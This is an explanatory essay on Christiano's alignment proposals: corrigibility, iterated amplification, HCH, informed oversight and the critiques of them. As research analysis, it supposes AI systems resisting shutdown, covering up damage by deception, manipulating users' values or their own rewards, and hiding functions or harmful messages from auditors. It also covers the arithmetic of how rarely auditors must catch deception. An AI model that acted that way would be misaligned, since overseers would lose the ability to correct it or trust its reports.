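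His first claim was that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible if its user wants it to be. "Benign" here means that the agent optimizes in accordance with its user's preferences. The argument has three steps:

1. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences.
2. These include preferences about the agent itself. She wants it to stop when she presses the off button, and she does not want it to lie to her.
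3. If she is unhappy, on average, with how corrigible it is, the agent must be mistaken about her short-term preferences.

An act-based agent needs no special shutdown mechanism, because it stops when its user wants it to. The MIRI paper instead tried to combine two utility functions, one for normal operation and one for shutdown, so that the agent would have no reason either to protect the off button or to press it. Christiano applied the same reasoning to Stephen Omohundro's claim that almost any AI will protect its utility function from modification. Omohundro had treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as a rather odd exception, but Christiano expected them to be the normal case.

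The third step is nearly true by definition, so the claim depends on how likely the agent is to be mistaken. Christiano repeated that the agent's predictions are easy. He argued that judging whether a proposed action would mislead somebody is simpler than inventing a clever deception, so an AI capable of the deception should be capable of the judgment. A smarter AI should also be better at predicting its overseer, and researchers would see long in advance whether the predictions were good enough. He set aside the problem of an AI whose predictions fail in situations unlike its training. He looked to adversarial training to address it, in which developers search for inputs that make the AI misbehave and train it on them.

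He contrasted this with an AI that is corrigible only as a means to an end. Suppose an AI pursues what it takes to be its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction because correction usually serves them. If its version of those values differs slightly from hers, the two become adversaries as soon as she tries to change it. Christiano thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had this weakness. In that approach, an AI treats a person's behavior as evidence about the values it should maximize. If its method of inference is slightly wrong, it may conclude that it knows the person's values better than she does.

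### The basin of attraction

The second claim in *Corrigibility* was that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time. An agent that simply pursues its imperfect estimate of the overseer's preferences will build successors that pursue the same estimate, so the error persists or grows. A corrigible agent wants its successors to pursue the overseer's actual preferences. It does not know these exactly, but it knows that she would like its estimate to improve, so it helps her find the error, and the estimate becomes more accurate.

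Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that AI systems that start out close enough to corrigible tend to become more so. He compared a series of AI systems, each designing the next, to walkers along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the middle, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. This idea was also an important part of his hope for iterated amplification, which builds stronger systems out of weaker ones and could let small errors accumulate.

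Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to an AI's mind would make it stop being corrigible, and that designers have to make those changes unlikely. He also accepted that corrigibility learned from examples could fail in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky feared that a principle that looked safe in a weak AI might lead to extreme behavior when a much smarter AI reconsidered it. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than to be a principle that the AI would re-examine.

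Later critics separated two claims within the metaphor. The first is that a fully corrigible AI will stay corrigible, because it notices and repairs any drift. The second is that a roughly corrigible AI will help make itself fully corrigible. The second claim is stronger, because it requires that the AI not get stuck along the way, for example with a plausible but faulty notion of "helping" that it has no reason to fix.

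Byrnes doubted even the first. He imagined an AI devoted to its supervisor that learns how much she loves her best friend and comes to care about the friend too. It resolves to help the supervisor unless she someday tries to hurt the friend. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems harmless, and it has a reason to keep the exception. Byrnes argued that an AI changes constantly as it learns and cannot know how a thought will affect its goals before having it. Shah replied that any goal can drift in this way, including the goal of making money, so the story gave no special reason to doubt corrigibility. Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but he did not think the basin of attraction solved it, as others had proposed.

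The overseer can also change, which creates a different problem. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagined a valet whose aging employer wants to leave money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet can steer him toward low administrative costs, animal welfare or medical research, and each would fit his employer's original ideas. Armstrong concluded that corrigibility in hard cases requires working out what the person really values.

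Christiano replied that the user could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it answered that it wanted to change her beliefs without her noticing, she would object and it would stop. If it lied, further questions would force it to tell more and more lies, which would be a flagrant failure of corrigibility. Armstrong was not fully persuaded, since an AI can mislead people with truthful answers.

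In the same discussion, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, described an AI that is completely honest but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It presents arguments clearly and answers every question truthfully, yet convinces its user of something false. Because she now sincerely holds that view, a corrigible AI will serve it. Christiano agreed that the AI must be corrigible to the current user, because otherwise there would be no basin of attraction. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin by changing the user's views. Christiano's aim was for the AI to influence its user's values only in ways she wants, leaving her no worse off than if she had reflected without it. He did not expect this to eliminate moral error. The user's values could therefore still drift even if the AI remained corrigible to her.

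By June 2022, Christiano was also more guarded about training. He described an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, tidy up without mentioning it, hide the evidence badly, or replace the vase and lie so well that she never finds out. She rates honesty above a clumsy cover-up, but she rates a perfect cover-up highest. The highly rated behaviors therefore fall into two groups, honesty and successful deception, with poorly rated behaviors between them. Christiano wrote that he did not think starting training on the honest side would robustly prevent the AI from crossing to the deceptive one.

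### Training for corrigibility directly

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts much of this picture, including the basin, but does not accept that corrigibility will come from serving a user's preferences. In 2024, he pointed out that most short-term preferences have nothing to do with corrigibility. Someone who asks a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee. If the robot weighs all her preferences together, it may sacrifice her wish to stay in control whenever it expects to please her more in other ways. An early AI will also probably have learned stand-ins for her preferences, such as praise or a smile. It might calculate that by resisting shutdown it would lose some points but gain more overall.

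This objection addresses the weakest part of Christiano's first claim. He had shown that an AI can easily predict that its user would object to manipulation. Harms asked why the user's objection should always outweigh everything else. He also questioned Christiano's assumption that an AI would consider a manipulative plan *because* it was manipulative. The plan might just look promising, with nothing to mark it as manipulation. One reader defended Christiano by arguing that act-based agents are safer mainly because they lack long-range goals and so have less to gain from resisting. That argument applies better to resisting shutdown than to deceiving the user when deception would raise the AI's immediate score.

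Harms proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only ultimate goal. If its overseer tells it to make money, it does so because obeying her is part of being corrigible, and it drops the task when she changes her mind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that giving an AI a second goal, such as curing cancer, is fragile because that goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. He also called his plan extremely dangerous and said slowing AI development would be wiser if it were possible. Hardly anyone had tested the idea, and he later said his attempt at a formal definition had failed.

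Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines several goals in a strict ranking. Deference to people comes first, followed by preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, the assigned task. No amount of success at the task can compensate for a loss on a higher-ranked goal. That would answer Harms's worry about trade-offs, and Nayebi proves guarantees within a mathematical model of shutdown. But the ranking gives up the simplicity that attracted Christiano, who expected corrigibility to follow from the user's own preferences.

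### As much foresight as the user

Christiano admitted that all three designs share approval-direction's basic drawback of having only as much foresight as their user. He added that this was in some sense why they were robust. The same limit rules out terrible plans that the user would see through. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and wants to explore an idea its overseer has never heard of. A faithful model of the overseer would provide no useful guidance on that idea.

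The user must therefore be roughly the intellectual equal of her AI. Christiano thought this less demanding than it sounds. She can get help from other AI systems, as Hugh does in iterated amplification. She need only be close to the AI's level, so it might be fine if she took days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. She can also delegate the evaluation to people she trusts, as software users already do with engineers at Google. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, by which time current thinking about AI would be obsolete.

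In this early account, the AI takes an action only if people can understand how it helps them. This rule is a strong safeguard, but it puts the AI at a severe disadvantage when competing with AI that doesn't follow it.

### Short-term preferences on reflection

In September 2019, Dai and Issa Rice pressed Christiano on this handicap. He had argued that AI working for people could adopt whatever strategies unaligned AI used to gain influence. They asked how AI could do this if it were limited to what its users understood. Christiano answered that the three original designs were never supposed to be more capable than their overseer. They were candidates for one step in a larger training process, and the AI that people finally used would learn from a much more capable overseer. He clarified that corrigibility is about "short-term preferences-on-reflection".

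"Short-term" still means that the preferences concern the AI's next actions or the near future. "On reflection" means that the person would have them if she thought about the matter long and well. Christiano usually meant preferences on reflection when he wrote "preference", and he thought corrigibility made little sense otherwise. A user surrounded by very capable AI may be unable to tell whether she is still in control, so her wish to remain in control has to be more than a wish to feel in control.

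In chess, a player's long-term preference is to win, and her short-term preference is for the move that looks best to her now. Her short-term preference on reflection is for the move she would choose after analyzing the position as thoroughly as possible, which is the move most likely to win. This is still a preference about one move, but it depends on all the move's consequences. One participant worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would give people junk food because they like the taste. The AI Christiano proposed would not, because people's preferences about what happens tonight depend partly on its later effects.

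The clarification addresses the complaint about limited foresight, since an AI can serve such preferences with plans its user could never have devised. But it weakens the earlier safeguard. Dai noted that the AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. It would then resist her attempt to turn it off, which MIRI's corrigible AI would allow.

Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if its user's reflective preferences favor corrigibility, and said that designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway. Otherwise, he saw three possibilities: the AI behaves corrigibly, does something its user would on reflection like even better, or makes a mistake that a smart AI should be able to foresee. Dai replied that the last possibility was not easy to rule out. An AI might correctly learn that its user wants to be able to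 switch it off, but still be wrong about how she would reflect or whose reflection it should consult.

The robustness argument relied on predictions that require only a vague understanding of people, such as that they don't want to be killed or deceived. Predicting what someone would want after long reflection is much harder, and coherent extrapolated volition also requires it. Christiano's version is more modest because it concerns only the AI's next action. But he wrote that the distinction between short-term and long-term preferences matters little if an AI estimates them perfectly. An AI that knew exactly which action its user would endorse after considering every consequence would act as if it knew her deepest values.

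The distinction matters when the AI's estimate is wrong. An AI that is slightly wrong about its user's ultimate values may work against her for as long as it runs, while one that is slightly wrong about what she wants next should still know that she wants to be consulted. Christiano did not claim to have a definition of what a person "actually" prefers. He thought an idealized process of reflection was the best available way to capture it, though it could fail, for example if reflection made her selfish in ways she would now reject. He agreed with Dai that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the approach was most likely to fail by producing an AI that was not.

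## Iterated amplification

To get around an act-based agent's limited foresight, Christiano proposed having the agent help its overseer, so that the two become more capable together. He turned this idea into an algorithm, ALBA, in February 2016, and later into iterated amplification.

### The training loop

ALBA starts with a person, H, and a learning algorithm that trains AI by reward. It proceeds in rounds:

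1. H scores the actions of a first agent, A1, until it reliably chooses actions that H rates highly. A1's decisions are no better than H's, but it runs much faster, and engineers can make as many copies of it as they like.
2. H takes more time over each decision and consults copies of A1. Christiano's example was an hour of thought with thousands of consultations. The team is slow and expensive, but it should decide better than H or A1 would alone.
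3. The team scores the actions of a second agent, A2, which is about as fast as A1 but learns from a better judge.
4. H forms a new team with copies of A2, which trains A3, and so on.

Building a stronger but slower team is amplification. Training a fast agent to reproduce or satisfy the team's judgments is distillation. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, allowed for several kinds of training in the first step: H could score the agent, demonstrate the task, or let the agent infer H's aims from H's behavior. His slides also show the opening line of a program for the whole loop, a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent". In outline, the loop is:

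```
def train_agent(H):
    A = untrained model
    repeat:
        team = H working with many copies of A    # amplification
        A = fast model trained by the team        # distillation
    return A
```

On the first pass A knows nothing, so H is effectively working alone.

In the 2018 version, a single agent learns continuously while copies of it help produce its training signal, so each round no longer needs a separate agent. This takes less computation and is closer to ordinary practice, but Christiano had noted a year earlier that if A helps define its own rewards, it could manipulate them so that they reward manipulation. He suggested having H sometimes decide without A's help, or consult an older version of A.

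DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by a similar loop. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times as it explores how the game might continue. The search finds better moves than the network does by itself. The network is then trained to suggest those moves immediately, which makes the next search stronger. In Go, the rules provide an outside standard by determining who has won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, stressed that their method has no such outside standard. Instead, how H divides up the work and combines the results implicitly defines a good answer.

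The loop also has to be cheap enough to compete with ordinary training. In March 2017 Christiano described costs he would be happy with. Scoring the agent and training it to behave well in unusual situations might add 10 per cent to the ordinary cost of training. A team might cost 1,000 times as much to run as the agent, but would add just another 10 per cent if trainers consulted it on one in 10,000 of the agent's decisions. He thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually produce benign versions of the best systems of this type.

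### Breaking up a question

In the simplest kind of amplification, H answers a hard question by asking copies of A easier ones. Suppose H has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. An AI that imitated human judgments would reproduce human mistakes, and one that learned from results would wait ten years for each new example. Christiano and his co-authors suggest a breakdown along these lines:

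- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of riders does each one serve well or badly?
  - How many people can it carry on the busiest routes?
  - How often will it be late or out of service?
- Which design costs less?
  - What did comparable projects cost to build?
  - What will maintenance cost over the years?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each design?

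Copies of A answer the narrower questions, and H uses their answers to settle the broader ones. How to weigh present costs against future costs depends partly on what people care about, as does the final comparison of usefulness with cost. A is meant to learn these value judgments from H while it learns to forecast ridership.

This does not have to be an efficient way to analyze a transit system. If ten copies working together do even 10 per cent better than one, A can learn from the team's answers. Once trained, A answers the main question directly, without the breakdown, and may reach its answer by a completely different route.

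Christiano had described the theoretical limit of this process in January 2016. He called it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". H answers a question with access to a machine, and the machine answers exactly as H would if H had access to the same machine:

HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, given access to HCH.

The definition refers to itself, but one can approximate it in levels. At level 1, H works alone. At each higher level, H can consult two copies of the level below. Level n contains 2^n − 1 people, which is 1,023 at level 10 and more than a million at level 20. If distillation were perfect, a single fast model would give the same answer as the whole group.

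In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano called HCH the best precisely specified model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", although he saw problems with it. HCH gives an exact meaning to "considered at length" in approval-direction, but its answer might differ from that of one person who thinks for years. That person learns, remembers and changes her mind, whereas each member of HCH starts from scratch and passes on only what fits into an answer. One participant in a discussion of HCH guessed that ten levels, with ten sub-questions per person and a day to answer each, might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. That is more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. Another participant pointed out that one day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

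### What each round must preserve

Christiano argued by induction that the final agent would be benign. If H is benign and distillation works, A1 is benign. If A1 is benign and amplification works, so is the team that trains A2, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Distillation therefore has to produce agents that stay benign even in situations unlike their training, and amplification has to add ability without adding new aims. (Stuart Armstrong doubted that this could work in principle, because he did not think "aligned" had a meaning apart from an agent's capacity.)

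The loop must also not stall. Christiano required that for any level of ability short of the maximum, some agent below that level can form a team above it. He also required that a better agent never make a worse team. Suppose the agents' abilities leveled off at some ceiling. By the first requirement, some agent below the ceiling can form a team above it. The agents would eventually reach that agent's level, and by the second requirement, their team would also exceed the ceiling. The argument treats ability as a single scale, which Christiano admitted was a "leaky abstraction". It also assumes its main premise, that for any obstacle, some team can get past it.

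A team of agents can fail even if all its members mean well. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which another researcher wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views. Another group takes on this task without knowing its purpose and counts every view three times, which gains the operator nothing. The FAQ describes how to prevent such failures as an open question.

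### Informed oversight

Distillation has its own difficulty, which Christiano described in March 2016 as the informed oversight problem. An overseer may be more capable than the agent it supervises and still not know what the agent knows. Yudkowsky later gave the example of an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can test whether the program solves cubes, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cell-phone signals. An overseer that rewards the program for solving cubes may also be rewarding any hidden function.

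Christiano thought the overseer should be able to inspect the agent's reasoning. One possibility was to train a second model to explain the agent's actions, with the two models sharing weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The explainer would then have access to much of the information the agent had used, and the overseer could question the explainer in detail.

Thorough questioning is expensive, so the team would do it at random. In rough terms, suppose the team audits a fraction p of the agent's actions, and an audit exposes a deception with probability d. If the agent gains G from a deception and loses L when the team exposes it, deception doesn't pay as long as

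p × d × L > G.

If auditors check one action in 10,000 and recognize every deception they check, the penalty has to be more than 10,000 times the gain to deter deception. If they usually can't recognize a deception, the detection probability d is close to zero and even enormous penalties do little. Informed oversight is the problem of keeping d high.

The FAQ predicted that honest explanations would be the easiest way for an agent to earn its reward, because lies would eventually become inconsistent. But nothing guaranteed that an agent's explanations would match its thinking, and Christiano was concentrating on this part of the agenda in 2018. The problem is more serious because a distilled agent may not follow its overseers' reasoning. Even if H understands every step in the comparison of transit systems, A may reach the same answer by a shortcut that is hard to understand.

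The overseer does have one advantage, because each new agent is more capable than the last but less capable than the team that trains it. The FAQ described this pattern as two steps forward and one step back. Christiano hoped that a team could always understand an agent somewhat weaker than itself if the team could see what the agent was thinking.

### Reliability amplification

Amplification can also multiply mistakes. Suppose an agent gives a disastrous answer 1 per cent of the time, and a team needs ten good answers to reach its conclusion. The team then fails about 9.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^10). If each of those ten answers depends on ten others, the failure rate is about 63 per cent.

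In October 2016, Christiano proposed interleaving this process with reliability amplification, which combines several runs of an agent into a more dependable one. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three independent runs each fail with probability p, the majority fails when at least two of them do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 1 per cent, this is 0.0298 per cent, or about 3 failures in 10,000. A team that needs ten answers and checks each one this way fails about 0.3 per cent of the time, less often than the single agent it started with. The checking triples the computation.

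The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Three copies of the same trained model have the same weights, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes. If all their failures coincide, the majority still fails 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy. Even if only a tenth of each copy's failures are common to all three, the majority fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as in the independent case.

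Voting can even make things worse on particular questions. If a misleading argument fools the agent 60 per cent of the time, it will fool a majority of three 65 per cent of the time. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, to be addressed by security amplification, which aims to reduce the number of inputs that can make an agent go wrong. Reliability amplification is for an agent that has a small probability of being unsafe on any question.

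Some questions also have more than one good answer. Christiano imagined an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three such agents will usually give three different answers, so there is no majority. He proposed having the three agents discuss the question, each suggest an action, and vote for every suggestion they find acceptable. This works only if the sound agents can recognize good suggestions at least somewhat better than chance. The three must also be about equally capable, because two well-meaning people are unlikely to win an argument with a malicious superintelligence, even if they outvote it at first.

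Discussion also leaves the agents less time to think about the question itself, so each round of checking reduces their ability somewhat. Christiano thought it plausible, though "definitely not a sure thing", that amplification would add more ability than checking removed.

### The 2018 experiments

The October 2018 paper tested whether an agent can learn from a team that includes copies of itself, without being given correct answers. Christiano and colleagues chose five small computer science problems with known efficient solutions, which, as Christiano and Amodei put it, they pretended not to know. A short program, rather than a person, played the role of H and split each question into easier ones by a fixed rule.

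| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle of 64 items repeats k times? | Find where it is halfway through, then repeat from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then find the values it depends on | 6,000 |
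| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network of 64 points? | Find the first point on the way, count the steps from there and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

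In permutation powering, for example, the agent might have to find where an item lands after 12 shuffles. The program asks the agent where it lands after 6, and then where the item in that position lands after another 6. To answer a question about 6 shuffles, the program asks two questions about 3, which it can work out by looking up single shuffles. At first the agent's answers are useless, but the program can handle two or three shuffles without help. Once the agent learns to give these answers itself, the program can use them to answer questions about 4 to 7 shuffles correctly, and so on up to 63.

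Christiano and colleagues also reduced how often they needed to consult H by training a second model to predict which sub-questions the program would ask and how it would combine the answers. This model, rather than the program, then generated the agent's training examples. It only had to learn how to break a problem down, which is much easier than solving it.

They compared the result with direct supervision, in which the same kind of model learns from correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest increase in training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce the answers that direct supervision is given. However, amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while direct supervision needed tens of millions of correct answers. If each call were a question to a human expert, that difference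 would determine whether the training was affordable.

The experiments therefore answered one serious doubt about the method, which was that training might settle on confident but wrong answers. The agent, A, learned from a target that changed as A improved, and no one told it whether the target was right, but training still converged on the correct answers. A was always less accurate than the team, and the team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than A was on the easier questions those depended on, but these losses did not build up enough to stop progress.

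The tasks were unusually favorable, however. In a shortest-path problem, the program could check whether a proposed first step was really next to the starting point, and it returned a question mark if the answers it received were inconsistent. H has no such test for a forecast of transit ridership. Christiano and colleagues also chose the mix of training questions by hand so that the agent would practice every kind of sub-question it might meet. They wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to do it the way people do. Because a shortest path doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, the results are evidence that amplification can add ability, but not that it preserves alignment.

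### People and later models

The case for human decomposition rested mainly on an analogy with organizations, which often achieve far more than their members could alone. Christiano and colleagues thought copies of A would be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no careers or office politics to distract them and can work one after another when a task can't proceed in parallel. But members of a real organization spend years learning how its parts fit together, while the copies may have only a short time to work on a fragment of the problem.

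Ought, a nonprofit research organization, set out to gather evidence on whether amplification preserves alignment when people carry it out, and whether they can use it to keep extending what they can do. Other proposed work would have tested the method on high-school mathematics, to find out whether a model that learns to break up problems does better than one trained directly on solutions. Mathematics is a harder test than the five tasks of 2018 because there is usually no fixed rule for choosing a helpful sub-question.

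Later experiments on supervising strong models have often left out decomposition. In weak-to-strong training, researchers use a weaker model to train a stronger one and measure how far the student surpasses its teacher. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined several weak models into a better teacher. They improved the weak models over repeated rounds, using only examples easy enough for people to label, and then merged their predictions token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The strong student improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

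This resembles amplification in that a group of weak supervisors trains something stronger than any of them. But nobody divides a question into parts or decides how to weigh the answers, so the method has no counterpart to H's judgments about what the city should value. Merging predictions word by word also doesn't show an overseer why the student answers as it does. The result supports the idea that weak teachers are worth combining, but it provides little evidence about informed oversight.

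Anthropic has used the same setup to test whether its AI model Claude can do research on oversight. Claude's task was to find better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. The score was the performance gap recovered, which is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the best performance the strong model could reach. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the ceiling is 90 and the student gets 75, the score is 0.5. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for the AI they may someday have to supervise. To calculate the score, though, researchers must already know the right answers. Christiano designed amplification for questions where nobody does, and a method that scores well on the first kind of question might not work on the second.

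### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the whole approach, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies between its paragraphs. His first complaint was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He imagined training good people to operate the parts of a computer by hand. If none of them understands what the computer is calculating, their goodness has no effect on what it does.

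Yudkowsky feared that HCH would work the same way. Suppose each worker is intelligent but knows only arithmetic, and has one day to learn some algebra. He did not see how a long succession of these workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced technique for training neural networks, unless they were carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence that none of them understood. Nothing would then ensure that the intelligence doing the thinking shared the workers' aims. He called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese.

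Christiano agreed that aligned workers could end up running an unaligned process, but he thought that misalignment came from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever will win approval. He aimed to start with agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He said the disagreement over whether people can solve hard problems under that restriction was about how far intellectual work can be broken down. He hoped to settle it by experiment, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions.

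Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which improves because the rules of Go determine who won each game. If a Go-playing network learned only from its own evaluations, running it for longer might help for a while, but it could then get stuck with nothing to show that its play had stopped improving. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as she liked. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time. Yudkowsky was willing to believe this of a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos, but much less willing to believe it of people with an IQ of 90 who live for a day. He understood the realistic version of the plan to start with agents of about that ability or lower.

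Yudkowsky was most interested in the proposal's use of imitation. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and would contain no hidden extras like the phone signals in the Rubik's Cube program. But he thought it was harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't tell apart from a particular master's than to build one that beats him. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would probably be smarter than any of them, and so would already be dangerous.

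Whether an imperfect imitation is safe depends on the imperfection. Yudkowsky would trust an AI that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent, but not one that merely convinced human judges it was human, because it could differ from a person in any way the judges failed to notice. The scheme trains new imitations on teams of the old ones, so flaws may compound. For example, if each round preserved 99 per cent of what made H trustworthy, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 rounds.

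Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he relied instead on informed oversight, together with training methods that prevent an agent from behaving very badly even on rare inputs. Agents trained this way would "mess up all over the place", but from a lack of ability, not because they were working against anyone. The FAQ gives a similar answer about 100 rounds. Imitation gets each new agent started, but most of the assurance comes from rewarding and auditing it afresh. On this view, the overseer establishes alignment again in every round, and corrigible agents help by asking for clarification when they are unsure. This is a good answer to the worry that a little alignment is lost each time one agent copies another, as long as the overseer can detect what has gone wrong. If it can't, it may reward the same flaw in every round.

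The two also disagreed about how much human testing would be needed. Christiano had once suggested training a million predictors of human behavior, comparing them, and testing them against a real person wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky imagined a bad predictor that behaves honestly except for a one-in-a-million chance of sending a harmful message. Each test would lower the odds that this predictor was honest by only a millionth. A million tests, each of which might take a person a full day, would lower the odds by a factor of about 2.7. He estimated that eliminating the bad predictors would take at least 14 million tests.

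Christiano replied that better mathematics could probably reduce this to a handful of tests per bad predictor, but he had lost confidence in the method for other reasons. He now preferred to inspect an agent's internal workings or verify its behavior. Yudkowsky could imagine tolerating a twentyfold slowdown, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much funding as he could use, because few people had ideas that addressed any part of the problem directly. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but thought that MIRI's research would face most of them too. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone persuaded him that informed oversight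 was impossible, or that no training method could make agents reliable on rare inputs.

### Taylor on formal analysis

Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's 2016 survey, had raised a different kind of objection in 2017. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, she praised Christiano for attempting a full solution but wrote that ALBA rests on a series of plausibility arguments. It is plausible that amplification and informed oversight each work, but researchers lack detailed models that would let them prove it. To analyze amplification formally, they would need a theory of people as reasoners with limited time and computing power. No existing theory described agents for whom HCH would work, and researchers would then also have to show that people are such agents, which would be a further challenge.

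Taylor thought much of the difficulty arose because ALBA is a method for aligning systems that learn from feedback, but it depends on human deliberation, which involves more than learning from feedback. For instance, a person can tell an AI whether a philosophical argument is good, but the person needs some way of working that out. For the same reason, Taylor doubted that ALBA could produce aligned versions of AI that got its power from logic, search or something like natural selection. Christiano answered that learning was already the main component of powerful AI and posed the hardest safety problems, so it was the right place to start.

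He was also more hopeful about theory. He thought researchers could analyze amplification with a general notion of optimization power, without a complete account of how people reason. He wanted an argument that started from plausible claims about the world, with very good evidence for each, though he didn't expect a formal proof. Engineers justify most things they build this way, but a bridge designer can test materials under heavier loads than the bridge will carry. It is less clear how anyone could test in advance whether oversight works on an AI more capable than any that exists.

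A critic in the same discussion asked how Christiano could ever be confident in a reasoning process that included a trained neural network. One way would be to understand good reasoning well enough to see that the process follows it, but a network is too opaque for that. Another would be to show that the process reaches the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating under ideal conditions, but nobody can run that comparison on the hardest questions. Christiano replied that if he watches an engineer less capable than himself build a toaster, and it makes toast, he can reasonably use it without a philosophical theory of toaster design. The critic was not satisfied, because a network could have hidden flaws that nobody would find by watching its construction.

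Christiano did not think the process had to reproduce ideal human reasoning. An aligned AI, he wrote, "doesn't need to share human preferences-on-reflection." It has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect however they choose.

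## The 2018 definition of an aligned AI

An AI that helps people stay in control while they reflect needs both the ability to help and the intention to. Christiano's definition of April 2018 covers only the intention. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when

> A is trying to do what H wants it to do.

The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI that is aligned in this sense. Christiano limited the problem to getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and set aside how to find out what the right thing is. An aligned AI would also try to find that out, but like a person, it might get the answer wrong.

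### The human assistant

Christiano explained the definition by comparing the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. He would call this assistant aligned with H, and he would consider the alignment problem solved if somebody built an AI that stood in the same relation to H. The assistant can still let H down in several ways:

- The assistant misunderstands an instruction, or is wrong about what H wants at that moment.
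- The assistant doesn't know enough about the world to foresee a bad side effect.
- The assistant foresees the side effect but doesn't know that H would mind it.
- The assistant sets out to build an aligned AI and builds an unaligned one by mistake.

More knowledge or skill would make these mistakes less likely, but it would not make the assistant more aligned in Christiano's sense, which concerns only the assistant's motives.

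The last item on the list is far more serious than the others. An unforeseen side effect might waste an afternoon of H's time, whereas a powerful unaligned successor might cause the disaster that alignment research is supposed to prevent. Christiano includes this item because the assistant's motive is the same in every case. Even a perfectly aligned AI is therefore not necessarily safe, since it could still cause a catastrophe if it were careless or not capable enough for its task.

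The comparison also fails for very weak systems. If an assistant can't recognize H or communicate with her, Christiano thought it might be meaningless to ask whether the assistant is aligned with her.

### Trying, wanting and the operator

The word "trying" makes alignment depend on what the AI is aiming at. Christiano thought this couldn't be inferred from what its developers trained it to do. Just as evolution selected people for reproduction without making it their aim, developers might train an AI to win approval and end up with one that aims at something else. The definition doesn't say how to find out what an AI is aiming at.

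Christiano usually had in mind an AI with one reasonably coherent aim. For a system that pursues several aims at once, he later suggested a stricter wording, under which the system is aligned if everything it is trying to do is what H wants. He wasn't satisfied with this version either. A separate dispute arose over cases in which it is hard to say what a system is trying to do.

The definition also leaves open why A is trying to do what H wants. One AI might try because it cares about the same things she does, and another because she pays it. Both are aligned with her as long as they keep trying, but the second has a reason to stop if somebody else offers more.

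The words "it to do" matter because what H wants the AI to do can differ from what she wants to achieve. Suppose H wants to finish a crossword. An AI that pursued her goals directly might fill in the answers, but she wants it to wait until she asks for a hint. The definition shares this focus with Christiano's act-based agents.

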